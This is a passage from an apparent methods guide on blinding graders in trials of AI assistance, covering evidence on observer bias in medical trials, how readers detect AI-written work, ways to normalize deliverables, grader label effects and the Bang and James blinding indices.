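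They compared odds ratios. For a bad outcome, an odds ratio of 1 means that the treatment made no difference, and a lower number means more benefit. Dividing the unblinded assessors' odds ratio by the blinded assessors' gives a *ratio of odds ratios*:

$$\text{ROR} = \frac{\text{odds ratio from unblinded assessors}}{\text{odds ratio from blinded assessors}}$$

A value below 1 means that unblinded assessors found more benefit than blinded ones. The average over 21 trials was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), so where blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.80, unblinded ones would typically have found about 0.51. The often-quoted figure that unblinded assessors exaggerate odds ratios by 36% comes from this average.

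In the median trial, this gap came from misclassifying only 3% of the patients. Suppose a hypothetical trial has 100 patients in each arm, and blinded assessors count 50 treated patients and 40 controls as improved. An unblinded assessor agrees with them on 97% of the patients but counts three more treated patients and three fewer controls as improved. The count is now 53 against 37, and the difference between the arms has grown from 10 patients to 16.

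The same group published two more reviews of this kind. The 2013 review covered outcomes scored on a scale, which most resemble marks for a plan. Unblinded assessors exaggerated the effect by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.40), according to *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, an overview of research on flaws in trial design. In the invented trial, that would be about 0.47 points, compared with a true gain of 0.6. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (2014) covered the time until an event such as a relapse, where unblinded assessors exaggerated the effect by 27% (7% to 43%).

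Monaghan and colleagues quote the three results as exaggerations of 27%, 36% and 68%. The 68%, which is for the scale scores, expresses the 0.23 standard deviations as a share of the average treatment effect, which was small, while the other two describe changes in a ratio. The larger percentage therefore doesn't mean that the assessors who gave scale scores were the most biased.

### Comparing assessors within one trial or between trials

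Researchers can also compare trials that had blinded assessors with trials that did not. Many more trials are available for this, but they differ in other ways too. One team may have treated sicker patients, used a higher dose or lost track of more people. When a blinded and an unblinded assessor judge the same patients in the same trial, those factors are the same for both, so a difference between their judgments is much easier to attribute to blinding.

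Comparisons within a trial are also more precise. Suppose researchers want to measure a grading bias by running the invented trial twice, once with blinded graders and once with unblinded ones, using 80 new participants each time. The standard error of the difference between the two estimated gains would be

$$\sqrt{0.46^2 + 0.46^2} \approx 0.65 \text{ points}$$

If one blinded and one unblinded grader instead score the same 80 plans, differences in true quality cancel out. Only severity and remaining error contribute, and the standard error falls to

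$$\sqrt{\frac{2(0.25+1.75)}{40} + \frac{2(0.25+1.75)}{40}} \approx 0.45 \text{ points}$$

A bias of 0.4 points would still be hard to detect in a trial of this size, which is why the medical reviews pool many trials.

The largest recent comparison between trials, known as MetaBLIND, found no average bias. In *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) used 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses. Each meta-analysis combines trials that ask the same question, so the team could compare blinded and unblinded trials of similar treatments. For assessors judging subjective outcomes, the analysis covered 397 trials and found a ratio of odds ratios of 1.01, where 1 would mean no average difference between blinded and unblinded trials.

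The ratio rose from 0.94 for the least subjective outcomes to 1.10 for the most subjective, although the estimates are too uncertain to establish a trend. If assessors' hopes were affecting the results, the ratio should have fallen as outcomes became more subjective. Moustgaard and colleagues were surprised by the lack of an average effect, and recommended that others repeat the study and that researchers keep blinding in the meantime.

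Three years later, Pitre and colleagues combined 47 studies of blinding and did find a bias. The estimates below mostly concern yes-or-no outcomes, but 108 of the 397 trials from Moustgaard and colleagues scored outcomes on a scale, and the team converted those results to odds ratios.

| Source | How it compares assessors | Trials | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues | Within the same trial | 21 | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) |
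| Pitre and colleagues | Within the same trial | 83 | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Between trials | 1,579 | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) |
| Moustgaard and colleagues | Between trials | 397 | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |

Pitre and colleagues also report a between-trial estimate, adjusted for other differences in trial design, that shows no bias (1.04). It comes from a single study with 46 meta-analyses and 397 trials, the same numbers as MetaBLIND's analysis of assessors, so it is almost certainly the MetaBLIND result again rather than independent support.

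### Why the results differ

Chance may explain part of the disagreement. The intervals from Hróbjartsson and from Moustgaard overlap between 0.86 and 0.96, so a modest average bias of around 10% would fit both, as well as the two estimates from Pitre and colleagues.

Misclassifying trials as blinded or unblinded could also hide a bias. Many teams don't report who was blinded, so Moustgaard and colleagues often had to infer it, for example by assuming that assessors were blinded in placebo-controlled drug trials that called themselves double-blind. If a fifth of the trials in each group were misclassified, a true ratio of 0.64 would appear as about 0.77. Such errors would have to be very common to produce 1.01 on their own. Leaving out the trials with unclear blinding did not change the result either.

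Blinding can also fail during a trial. An assessor who works out the treatment from its side effects still counts as blinded but may judge like an unblinded one, which makes trials with blinded and unblinded assessors look more alike.

Other differences between trials are harder to allow for. Moustgaard and colleagues found that trials with blinded assessors also tended to have better safeguards elsewhere, such as hiding the next assignment from the people enrolling patients. That should make unblinded trials look more exaggerated. But unblinded trials may also more often test treatments under everyday conditions, where patients skip doses and benefits are smaller, which could cancel out the assessors' exaggeration. Adjusting for several design features, one at a time, made little difference, but nobody had measured everything that might matter.

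The choice of trials may also matter. MetaBLIND could include only meta-analyses that contained both blinded and unblinded trials, so it would miss any field where everyone blinds assessors because the outcome is so easy to influence. The three within-trial reviews by Hróbjartsson's group may have the opposite problem, because researchers who use two sets of assessors may already expect them to disagree. Those reviews also covered only 51 trials in total.

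An average near zero can also hide large biases in individual trials. Pitre and colleagues point out that unblinded assessors may overestimate benefits in some trials and underestimate them in others. MetaBLIND had too little information to show whether results varied more without blinding.

For trials with graded deliverables, the within-trial evidence deserves more weight because it isolates the effect of the grader's knowledge and mostly concerns outcomes that require judgement. It shows that unblinded assessors can distort a result, but researchers cannot correct an unblinded trial of AI by subtracting 0.23 standard deviations, because the bias may run the other way. In medicine, assessors on average favoured the new treatment, whereas graders who distrust AI may favour work done without it. Monaghan and colleagues warn that no analytical technique can reliably remove this kind of bias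 once it is in the data.

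## Signs of AI in the work and how to remove them

A deliverable's wording and formatting may reveal which trial arm it came from, even after researchers remove every name, file date and upload time. If people with AI tend to submit plans with tidy headings and a cheerful last paragraph, a grader can sort the plans by arm without labels.

A *stylistic tell* is a feature of wording, layout or code style that suggests AI use, like the em dashes in GDPval's deliverables. *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia* (2026) compared three chatbots' answers to parents' questions. It describes its method as "model-name blinding rather than complete style blinding" because reviewers might recognise a model from the length, layout or recurring phrases of its answers. *Normalization* means editing all the deliverables to a common form so that their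 style reveals less about which trial arm they came from.

### What graders notice

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), nine paid readers labeled nonfiction articles as human or AI and explained each decision. The best readers most often pointed to words that AI overuses, followed by formulaic structure and a lack of originality. They also noticed that journalists repeat "says" where AI switches to "notes" or "explains". The weakest readers looked at some of the same features but wrongly took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. They also wrongly thought that people make fewer grammatical errors than AI does.

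For plans, the best list of signs is in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, for which Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers why they thought a research proposal was human or AI. For code, *AICD Bench* (2026), a test set for detection software, includes a list of typical features compiled by an AI model.

| Deliverable | Taken as a sign of AI | Taken as a sign of a human |
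|---|---|---|
| Articles | "Crucial", "vibrant", "testament"; formulaic structure; vague, optimistic endings | Plain repetition of "says"; grammatical slips |
| Research plans | A "too clean" look; five neat steps; round-number timelines; no citations; machine-learning buzzwords | Citations with author and year; private jargon such as "donuts" and "blobs"; "we"; a narrow, feasible scope |
| Code | Comments that read like a tutorial; redundant checks | Quick fixes; unfinished parts; commented-out experiments |

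These signs are unreliable. Liu's reviewers sometimes read the same feature of the same proposal in opposite ways, and one guessed AI because they had "already selected two humans". In *Beyond Generating Code* (2023), teaching staff on a data visualization course correctly believed that GPT used programming libraries in unusual ways and misread its own charts. They also wrongly believed that it never wrote informally, so they mistook some of its homework for students' work.

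### Thirty-two research proposals

Liu and colleagues started with eight real research projects in physics and astronomy. For each one, a graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic wrote a one-page proposal without AI. Three AI models from mid-2025 (ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek) each wrote one from the same title, background and goal, for a total of eight human and 24 AI proposals.

The team tried to make the human and AI proposals look alike. Every proposal had four sections with the same headings, and the method had to fit into at most five steps and under 300 words. The team then used ChatGPT to correct typos and grammar in the human proposals, with as few other changes as possible, and left the wording of the AI proposals unchanged. It also removed all names and gave every page the same visual format.

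Four faculty members or senior postdocs read all 32 proposals. They correctly identified 79% of the AI proposals and 72% of the human ones. Because 75% of the proposals came from AI, a reviewer could have reached 75% overall accuracy by answering "AI" every time. The average of the two rates, about 76%, is a fairer measure because guessing would give 50% however many proposals came from AI. Individual reviewers were right on between 59% and 88% of the proposals.

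Two newer AI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, classified every proposal correctly. A smaller one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, recognised all the human proposals but only 67% of the AI ones. There were only eight human proposals, so a model that recognised all of them could still have a true accuracy on human proposals as low as about two in three. Still, the two strongest models detected differences that the template and the grammar pass had not removed.

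Each reviewer also scored the proposals from 1 to 5 on clarity, methods, resources and feasibility. The averages were:

| Who wrote the proposal | Human reviewers | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.25 | 4.63 | 4.66 |
| Claude | 3.52 | 4.25 | 4.16 |
| DeepSeek | 3.74 | 4.53 | 4.41 |
| Human researcher | 3.52 | 3.59 | 3.47 |

The human reviewers gave AI and human proposals almost identical average scores (3.51 and 3.52), while both AI reviewers scored the AI proposals nearly a point higher. That preference matters a good deal when AI does the grading. The human reviewers' results also varied widely between projects. They preferred the researcher's proposal in five of the eight, and AI's largest lead was on a project where the human proposal scored only 2.4.

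Liu and colleagues report that AI's lead was larger where the human proposal was worse, with a correlation of −0.95. Much of that correlation arises because the lead is the AI score minus the human score, so a low human score widens it even if the AI proposals are equally good on every project.

The human reviewers gave the AI proposals their lowest marks for feasibility (3.24 on average), and they had also named unrealistic timelines as a sign of AI. An unrealistic timeline is a fault in the plan, so graders should mark it down. An editor who corrected it to protect the blinding would be improving the plan.

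### Why detection rates vary so much

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI content from human content. Accuracy ranged from 28% to 100%. Seventeen studies concluded that people could not reliably beat chance, and six concluded that they could. Of 24 results on text, only two were clearly above 50%.

That last count is too pessimistic. Ramos based the margin of error on the number of readers, regardless of how many texts each one judged, so two raters who identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy don't count as clearly better than chance. Both ends of the range are also unusual cases. The 100% comes from two expert poets judging poetry. The 28% is the chance that a language instructor would recognise a machine translation, and an instructor who rarely suspects machines can score far below 50%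 on that measure without mistaking signs of machine translation for signs of human work.

Experience using AI for writing explains a large part of the variation in how well people detect AI text. In the first experiment by Russell and colleagues, four people who never used AI for writing caught 57% of the AI articles and mislabeled about 52% of the human ones as AI, which is close to chance. Five people who often used AI for writing caught 93% and mislabeled about 3%, without any training. The non-users were nearly as confident as the frequent users. Over five experiments, the majority vote of the five frequent users was wrong on one of 300 articles, even though some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or "humanized" to disguise them.

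A trial rarely has five expert readers voting on each plan, so the readers' individual results are more relevant. One of the five caught 28 of 30 paraphrased GPT-4o articles, but only five of 30 from a newer model, o1-pro, and none of the 30 that o1-pro had humanized. This reader had relied too much on informality as a sign of human writing. The models tested are now old, and the study doesn't show how well the same readers would do with current ones. Even so, its results mean that researchers can't assume graders are unable to tell AI writing from human writing, particularly if the graders use chatbots every day.

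Readers are also better at spotting AI when they know it might be there. In one study in Ramos's review, people warned that their chat partner might be an AI recognised it 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who weren't warned. Graders in an AI trial usually know what the trial is about unless the researchers keep it from them.

Markers can also infer AI use from the quality of the work. In *A comparison of Human, GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 Performance* (Yeadon, Testrow and Peach, 2024), three markers graded 50 student and 50 AI submissions from a university coding course, and guessed correctly 85% of the time whether the author was a student or AI. The students averaged above 90%, while the 20 submissions from GPT-3.5 averaged between 31% and 49%, so a marker could have spotted many of those from their poor quality alone. Quality would be a much weaker clue in a trial where AI changes it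 only modestly.

### Work done with AI's help

Nearly all of these studies compare work written entirely by AI with work written entirely by people. In a trial, participants in the AI arm can rewrite the chatbot's answer, borrow one idea from it or ignore it.

People who write with a chatbot sometimes paste in its text. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, asked 21 people to write short opinion pieces on remote work with access to a chatbot. In 35 of the 41 pieces, most of the text closely matched a single chatbot message, and the typical piece was almost a verbatim copy. For a quick task with nothing at stake, assisted work may be about as recognisable as AI work. People probably edit more when they are writing a plan they will have to defend.

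One writer never sent the chatbot a message. When judges compared pairs of pieces and had to say which one a human wrote, they chose this writer's two pieces 72% and 76% of the time. Such a person would still belong to the AI arm of a trial. If ten of the 40 people in the AI arm of the invented trial ignored the chatbot, a grader who could always recognize AI prose would place all ten in the wrong arm.

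Tabach mainly tested whether a warning about AI detection changes how people write. Judges picked the warned writers' pieces as human 54% of the time, or about 52% excluding the one writer who never used the chatbot, so the warning did little to hide the use of AI. It may have had more effect on how people worked, since warned writers typically spent almost two minutes longer on each piece and several gave up on the chatbot. The groups were too small to test this properly, but the possibility is a reason not to ask trial participants to hide their use of AI by writing differently, because the request could change the behaviour the trial is measuring.

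Yeadon's markers also saw ten submissions in which half the charts came from students and half from GPT-4. They rated these 1.3 on average, on a scale from 0 (definitely AI) to 3 (definitely human), close to the 1.2 for GPT-4's best submissions and far from the students' 2.4. However, the researchers had assembled the mixed submissions at random from several people's charts, so a marker may have noticed the mismatch. A student who used GPT-4 throughout would hand in something more consistent.

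The evidence on how well people recognize AI-written code is limited and old. Developers in *Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning* (2024) identified the source correctly about 50% of the time for both Python and Java, and they mistook 59% of ChatGPT's code for human work. The teaching staff on the visualization course did better, with 38 right answers, eight wrong and eight "unsure", but they were judging whole homework assignments.

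Detection software has more trouble recognizing AI code when it is mixed with human code. *From Tokens to Files* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on files that AI had written from scratch and on human files that AI had changed. Given a file written entirely by AI and a human file, one good detector scored the AI file higher about 95% of the time. This fell to 65% and 57% on two sets of human files in which AI had only reworked or filled in passages. The surrounding code dilutes the evidence, and AI also copies the names and layout it finds there. Graders probably have the same difficulty with a small AI-assisted change to an existing project, which would help keep them blinded.

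### What each kind of editing hides and damages

| Method | What it hides | What it may damage |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | Headings, order and layout | Any benefit from AI's help in organising the work |
| Length limit | Differences in length | Useful detail |
| Code formatter | Spacing, indentation and line breaks | Very little |
| Manual edits | Whatever the editor recognises as a tell | Content, if the editor misjudges what is surplus |
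| AI rewrite of everything | Most differences in wording and layout | Clarity, precise meaning and the writer's own emphasis |

A *fixed template* works best when both arms get it before they start, because nobody then has to rearrange finished work. It can still leave a pattern. Liu's template allowed up to five steps, and reviewers came to see a neat five-step plan as a sign of AI. Requiring exactly four steps would have hidden that habit. A template also organises everyone's plan, including those of control participants who would have organised theirs badly. This removes part of what AI might have contributed if the real job starts with a blank page, but it doesn't matter if the job comes with a form, as a grant application does.

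A *length limit* hides the most obvious difference, which is length itself, and stops padding from earning marks. It too should apply from the start, because cutting finished plans at 800 words removes the endings of the longer ones, most of which may come from one arm. Even an early limit can hide a real benefit, for instance if AI helps people notice risks they would otherwise have missed but they have no room to mention them.

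A *code formatter* is a program that lays out code in a standard way without changing what it does. It is easy to use, but it doesn't hide much evidence of AI. When Xu and colleagues removed all formatting, their detector's accuracy (measured, as above, by how often it ranked an AI file above a human one) fell by only 3.5 percentage points. Simple features worked far better in Nirob's *Whitespaces Don't Lie* (2026), where a detector built on style and structure reached 99.5% on the same measure, so how well such features work depends heavily on the collection of code.

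Comments, the notes that programmers leave for human readers, reveal more than layout does. With the detector set to accuse 1% of human files wrongly, Xu and colleagues caught 47% of the files involving AI, and only 21% after they deleted the comments. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, went further. They deleted comments and type labels, replaced local names with v0, v1 and so on, and standardised the layout. The programs passed as many tests as before. AI judges who had been trying to tell which model wrote which program fell to chance in ten of 12 comparisons, but a classifier trained for the job could still separate most pairs of models. (All of this code came from AI, so the result may not carry over to human code.)

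Stripping the comments and names from code removes part of the evidence if the endpoint includes code quality. People who maintain code care about both, and METR's reviewers marked AI code down for poor documentation. The stripped version may be enough if a grader is judging only whether the method is sound.

*Manual edits* can remove signs of AI that no program would catch. In *AI in the Hot Seat*, a comparison of AI models with cardiologists, a cardiologist removed disclaimers and conversational filler from the AI answers to match the physicians' style, but was not allowed to add, delete or correct clinical information. The researchers then told the 30 evaluators that they were comparing 12 trainee doctors, so the evaluators had no reason to look for AI.

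Even an editor who follows such rules can change the meaning with an edit that looks harmless. If this happens more often in one arm than in the other, the editing biases the comparison.

An *AI rewrite* of every text is the most effective way to hide which arm each came from. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) used a language model to rewrite all the ideas, human and AI, in one style. In a small check, expert judges could then tell them apart only 50% of the time. Paraphrasing didn't fool expert readers in Russell's study, where only the AI articles were paraphrased. When every text has the same AI polish, graders can't use it to identify the arm.

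Rewriting every plan also gives the control arm some of the treatment. Suppose that 0.2 points of the true gain of 0.6 in the invented trial come from clearer writing. If a rewrite makes every plan equally clear, only 0.4 points remain. With the same spread of scores, the researchers would need 180 participants instead of 80 to have the same chance of detecting the gain. They would also be testing only the ideas in the plans, not the plans that people would actually use.

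A rewrite can also lose substance. In the invented library plan, for example, a model might change the instruction not to start "unless all 41,200 records are there" to "verify that the backup is complete", which is smoother but omits the number and the condition for stopping. Researchers can look for such changes by comparing a sample of rewritten plans with the originals, preferably using a checker who doesn't know which arm each plan came from.

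If both substance and clarity matter, one group of graders can score the substance of normalized copies while another scores the clarity of the originals. The second group may guess which work came from the AI arm, but this can affect only the clarity scores. Using two groups takes more grading time, though scoring clarity alone should be quick.

### The mathematics exams

In *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading*, Ding, Soldà and colleagues (2025) added AI solutions to the student submissions for two take-home algorithms exams at ETH Zurich. The graders didn't know about the experiment. The first exam had 134 student submissions and the second had 122, and each also had one submission from GPT-4o and one from o1-preview. GPT-4o narrowly failed both exams, while o1-preview passed both, with 62% and 92%.

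The raw AI solutions were easy to recognise, so a member of the teaching team who did no grading made four kinds of edit:

| Edit to the AI solutions | Why it helped | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted the repeated question | GPT often restated the problem before answering | Almost nothing |
| Removed surplus headings | GPT used several levels of them | How easily a grader finds each step |
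| Cut "unnecessary" thinking | GPT sometimes described its reasoning before the solution | Marks, if the passage held a useful idea or a mistake |
| Turned bullet points into paragraphs | Paragraphs looked more like students' writing | How clearly the steps stand apart |

After the grading, the team told the graders what it had done. One grader had been suspicious of the AI solutions to one exercise. The others said they couldn't tell the AI solutions from the students' even after learning which were which. The edits did not change the mathematics, so they left in GPT-4o's unjustified claims, which appeared in seven of the eight exercises.

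This result is encouraging for light editing, but the conditions made AI work unusually hard to spot. Only two submissions in each pile came from AI, so a grader had little chance to notice recurring habits. In the invented trial, half the plans would come from the AI arm. Students' proofs also vary a great deal in form, so an odd one stands out less. And the graders only reported their impressions afterwards. Asking them to guess who wrote each solution would have given stronger evidence.

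Researchers also couldn't copy the procedure directly in a trial, because the editor changed only the AI solutions. The third edit is the risky one because if an editor removes rambling passages from only one arm, and some of them contain errors, that arm's scores rise for a reason unrelated to the participants. The editor has to apply the same rules to every deliverable, so if a control participant restates the question, the editor should cut that paragraph too. The editor also shouldn't know which arm each deliverable came from.

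### Checking whether graders could still tell

The simplest check is to ask graders to guess the arm of each deliverable once their scores are final. Liu's human reviewers guessed before they scored, which could have influenced the marks. A common summary of the guesses, calculated separately for each arm, is Bang's blinding index:

$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{right guesses} - \text{wrong guesses}}{\text{all answers, including "unsure"}}$$

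The index is 0 when guesses are random and 1 when every guess is right. *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China* (2025) treats anything between −0.2 and 0.2 as good blinding. In that study, senior radiologists guessed whether diagnostic material came from AI or a junior colleague, and the index was within about 0.03 of zero for both. They were unsure in nearly half the cases, and only 52% of the guesses they did make were right. For Liu's reviewers, the index was 0.58 for the AI proposals and 0.44 for the human ones, so the template and grammar pass fell well short of blinding them.

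A small check can suggest that blinding held when it did not. In *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns* (2026), three raters each guessed which of three AI models had written each of 30 answers. They were right 38% to 47% of the time, against 33% by chance, and the paper concludes that the blinding held. But 30 guesses per rater are too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the models apart. The invented trial would have a similar problem. With one guess for each of the 40 plans in an arm, the index has a margin of error of about ±0.3, so even a result of zero would not rule out a true value above 0.2.

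A high index is also hard to interpret, because graders can guess from quality as well as style. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers AI gave to medical questions with and without access to a clinical guideline. Even with citations deleted from all the answers, experts recognised the guideline-based ones 98.5% of the time. The researchers suspect this was partly because those answers were more complete and better grounded. They stopped relying on the experts' scores for their main conclusion and used automated measures instead.

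Restyling could not have hidden that difference, and hiding it would have defeated the purpose of the study. It therefore helps to ask graders why they made each guess about AI use. A grader who answers "too many bullet points" has noticed a sign that better editing could remove, whereas one who answers "this one tested its backup" may have noticed the benefit that the trial set out to measure.

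## What graders do when they think AI was used

A grader's belief that a participant used AI harms a trial only if the belief changes the score. This change is called the *label effect*, and it can occur even when the belief is wrong. A grader who mistakenly suspects a control participant of using a chatbot may mark that participant's plan down just as much as one written with AI.

### The same work under different labels

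Researchers can measure a label effect by showing people identical work and changing only what they say about its author. *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025), a University of Hong Kong working paper, describes an experiment in which 1,026 engineers evaluated the same snippet of Python code, supposedly written by another engineer either with or without AI. Dataconomy's *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (2025) reports that, on an 11-point scale, the engineers rated the author's competence at 6.80 on average when told the code was written without AI and 6.18 when told it was written with AI, a drop of 0.62 points (0.31 standard deviations). The drop was larger when the author was a woman (0.83 points).

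According to the working paper, the engineers rated the competence of the code's author 9% lower, although the trade publication LeadDev reports that they rated the code itself 9% worse. A grader could think less of a programmer for using AI and still give the code full marks, so the experiment shows a stigma but doesn't measure how many points graders in a trial would deduct because of it. The engineers all worked for the same company, according to Machine Learning Times, so engineers elsewhere may react differently.

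*The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) used an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one trivial story in 99 styles. GPT-4 rewrote the story in 30 of those styles. Then 556 people each compared five pairs of passages, one by Queneau and one by GPT-4, and chose the passage in each pair that better matched the intended style. Some saw no author labels, some saw true labels and some saw swapped labels. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

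| Labels | People who chose GPT-4's passage | AI models that chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The paper's main figure for people, 13.7 percentage points, is the gap between swapped and true labels. Trial graders who correctly guess, despite the blinding, which work used AI are more like the people who moved from no labels to true ones, a shift of 7.5 points. If researchers compared the plans in the invented trial in pairs, a shift of this size would cut the AI arm's win rate from 58% to about 51%, leaving almost no visible benefit.

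The human label named Queneau, so some of the shift may reflect respect for a famous author rather than distrust of AI. Haverals and Martin found a similar bias when they repeated the experiment with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but they tested only AI models in the repeat.

In a few styles, the label had the opposite effect, and people chose GPT-4's passage more often when they knew AI had written it. One exercise banned the letter "e", but GPT-4's version used it nine times. People chose this faulty version 39% of the time when they knew it came from AI and 18% of the time when they thought Queneau had written it. In the science-fiction exercise, the figures were 61% and 55%. Only about 30 people judged each passage under each kind of label, so chance could explain both results.

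Haverals and Martin suggest that people resisted the label in the first of these exercises because they could check the rule. If so, checkable rubrics could protect scores, but only when graders actually check. The AI models had the same rule and chose the faulty passage far more often when they thought a human had written it (64% against 29%). One praised it for leaving out the letter "e".

The AI models also changed their reasons to suit the labels. When Queneau's Cockney passage was correctly labeled, they praised its heavy phonetic spelling as commitment to the accent. When it was labeled as AI-written, one model called it "caricatured". The people in the study gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether they would do the same. Still, a sensible written justification doesn't show that a grader ignored the label.

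One large trial, *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023), found no sign of a label effect. Cardiologists reviewed 3,495 heart ultrasound studies, each with an initial measurement of how much blood the heart pumps out per beat. Either an AI system or a sonographer, the specialist who normally makes this measurement, had produced it. The cardiologists corrected the measurement if necessary and then guessed whether it came from the AI or a sonographer.

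The specialists changed the AI's measurements by an average of 3.6 percentage points when they thought AI had made them, and by 3.4 when they thought a sonographer had. For the sonographers' measurements, the corresponding figures were 3.8 and 4.0. Both differences could easily be due to chance. The specialists' beliefs weren't assigned at random, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that randomly labels work as AI or human, but it comes from specialists doing their ordinary work.

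### From suspicion to bias

Suppose that graders in the invented trial take 0.5 points off every plan they believe is AI-made. This penalty is invented too, but it is a little smaller than the drop in the engineers' ratings, which would be about 0.64 points on this trial's scale. Suppose also that the graders flag 79% of the AI arm's plans and 28% of the control arm's, the rates at which Liu's reviewers attributed AI and human research proposals to AI. The AI arm then loses 0.395 points on average and the control arm loses 0.14, so the estimated gain falls by

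$$0.5 \times (0.79 - 0.28) = 0.255 \text{ points}$$

The graders' suspicion lowers the average estimate from 0.6 to 0.345, which understates the true gain by over 40%. The AI arm would do worse than the control arm in more than one in five repetitions, up from one in ten.

Adding graders or participants would not remove this bias, because graders share it. With about 240 people instead of 80, the trial would be as likely to detect the reduced gain as it originally was to detect the full one, but it would still underestimate the gain.

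The 79% comes from proposals that AI wrote entirely, so it probably overstates how often graders would recognise plans that people had edited. The next table keeps the penalty at 0.5 points and varies the detection rate. Two rows use the rates that Russell and colleagues found for people judging nonfiction articles.

| Graders in the invented trial | AI-arm plans flagged | Control plans flagged | Average estimated gain |
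|---|---|---|---|
| As good as Liu's reviewers | 79% | 28% | 0.35 |
| The same, but ten of the 40 people in the AI arm ignored the chatbot | 66% | 28% | 0.41 |
| As good as people who often write with AI | 93% | 3% | 0.15 |
| As good as people who never write with AI | 57% | 52% | 0.58 |
| Suspicious of nearly everyone | 90% | 90% | 0.60 |

Graders who suspect nearly everyone are unfair to the participants, but they don't bias the comparison between arms, because their suspicion lowers both arms' scores by the same amount. The most damaging graders can recognise AI work and also think badly of it, though these two traits may not often go together. In the engineers' experiment, the harshest ratings that LeadDev reports came from men who didn't use AI. They rated women who used it as 26% less competent. In Russell's study, people who never wrote with AI could hardly recognise AI writing. However,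 neither study measured both traits in the same people.

If graders instead favor AI-assisted work, the bias reverses. With Liu's detection rates, a bonus of 0.5 points would raise the average estimate to 0.855.

### How to ask graders for a guess

Researchers can measure how much suspicion differs between the arms by asking graders to guess whether AI was used once their scores are final. Asking earlier could influence the scores. In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, radiologists had to say whether the material came from AI before they made their own diagnosis, which could have affected the diagnosis. In He's trial, cardiologists guessed after each ultrasound study, so from the second one onward they knew the question was coming. With written plans, researchers can wait until a grader has scored all the plans, then show each one again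 and ask for a guess.

The form for recording graders' guesses can be short. A trial of spinal injections, described in *Study Protocol- Lumbar Epidural Steroid Injections for Spinal Stenosis (LESS)*, asks patients which treatment they think they had, how confident they are and why. In *The Early and Intensive Motor Training for Spinal Cord Injury Trial*, assessors first said whether they had learned the patient's treatment, and guessed only if they had not. In an AI trial, that first question would distinguish graders who overheard which arm a participant was in from those who suspected AI use because of features of the work, such as many bullet points.

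Confidence ratings help researchers interpret a modest success rate. If graders guess right 60% of the time, they may have a faint hunch about every plan, or they may be certain about a fifth of the plans and guess at random on the rest. In the second case, nearly all the confident guesses will be right, and researchers can reread those plans to find what revealed the AI use. Confident wrong guesses also matter because a grader can penalise a plan for AI use that never happened.

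### The James and Bang indices

A *blinding index* condenses the guesses into one or two numbers. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, give the full counts for He's trial:

| Cardiologist's guess | AI made the measurement | Sonographer made it |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 557 | 418 |
| Sonographer | 427 | 573 |
| Unsure | 756 | 764 |
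| Total | 1,740 | 1,755 |

For the AI measurements, Bang's index (right guesses minus wrong ones, as a share of all answers) is

$$\frac{557 - 427}{1{,}740} \approx 0.075$$

and for the sonographers' measurements it is (573 − 418) / 1,755, or about 0.088. (He's paper gives the same two numbers but attaches them to the opposite arms.) The index can fall as low as −1, when every guess is wrong. Both values here are well inside the usual limits of ±0.2, but Muñoz Laguna and colleagues call such limits ad hoc and recommend looking at the estimate and its confidence interval instead.

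The James index gives one number for the whole trial. With two arms and the usual weights, it is

$$\text{James index} = \frac{1 + U + (1 - U)K}{2}, \qquad K = \frac{W - C}{C}$$

*U* is the share of all answers that are "unsure". *W* is the share of definite guesses that are wrong, and *C* is the share that would be wrong by chance. The index is 0 if everyone guesses right, 0.5 if everyone guesses at random and 1 if everyone is unsure. Researchers usually treat a value above 0.5 as successful blinding.

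In He's trial, *U* is 0.435, *W* is 0.428 and *C* is 0.5, so *K* is about −0.14 and the James index is 0.68. The index looks reassuring mostly because of the "unsure" answers. The definite guesses alone would give 0.43, which is slightly worse than random guessing.

How often people say they are unsure depends partly on who asks them. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (Petroff, Bacak and colleagues, 2024) compared two hospitals in the same heart trial. At one hospital, 29% of patients said they didn't know which treatment they had received, compared with 72% at the other. Bang's index can also change depending on whether these answers are counted. *Sham-controlled trials in cardiovascular medicine* (Tanboga, 2026) gives an example from another heart trial, where 11 patients in one arm guessed right, two guessed wrong and 17 were uncertain. The index for that arm is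 0.30 with the uncertain patients and 0.69 without them, and the paper recommends publishing the raw counts.

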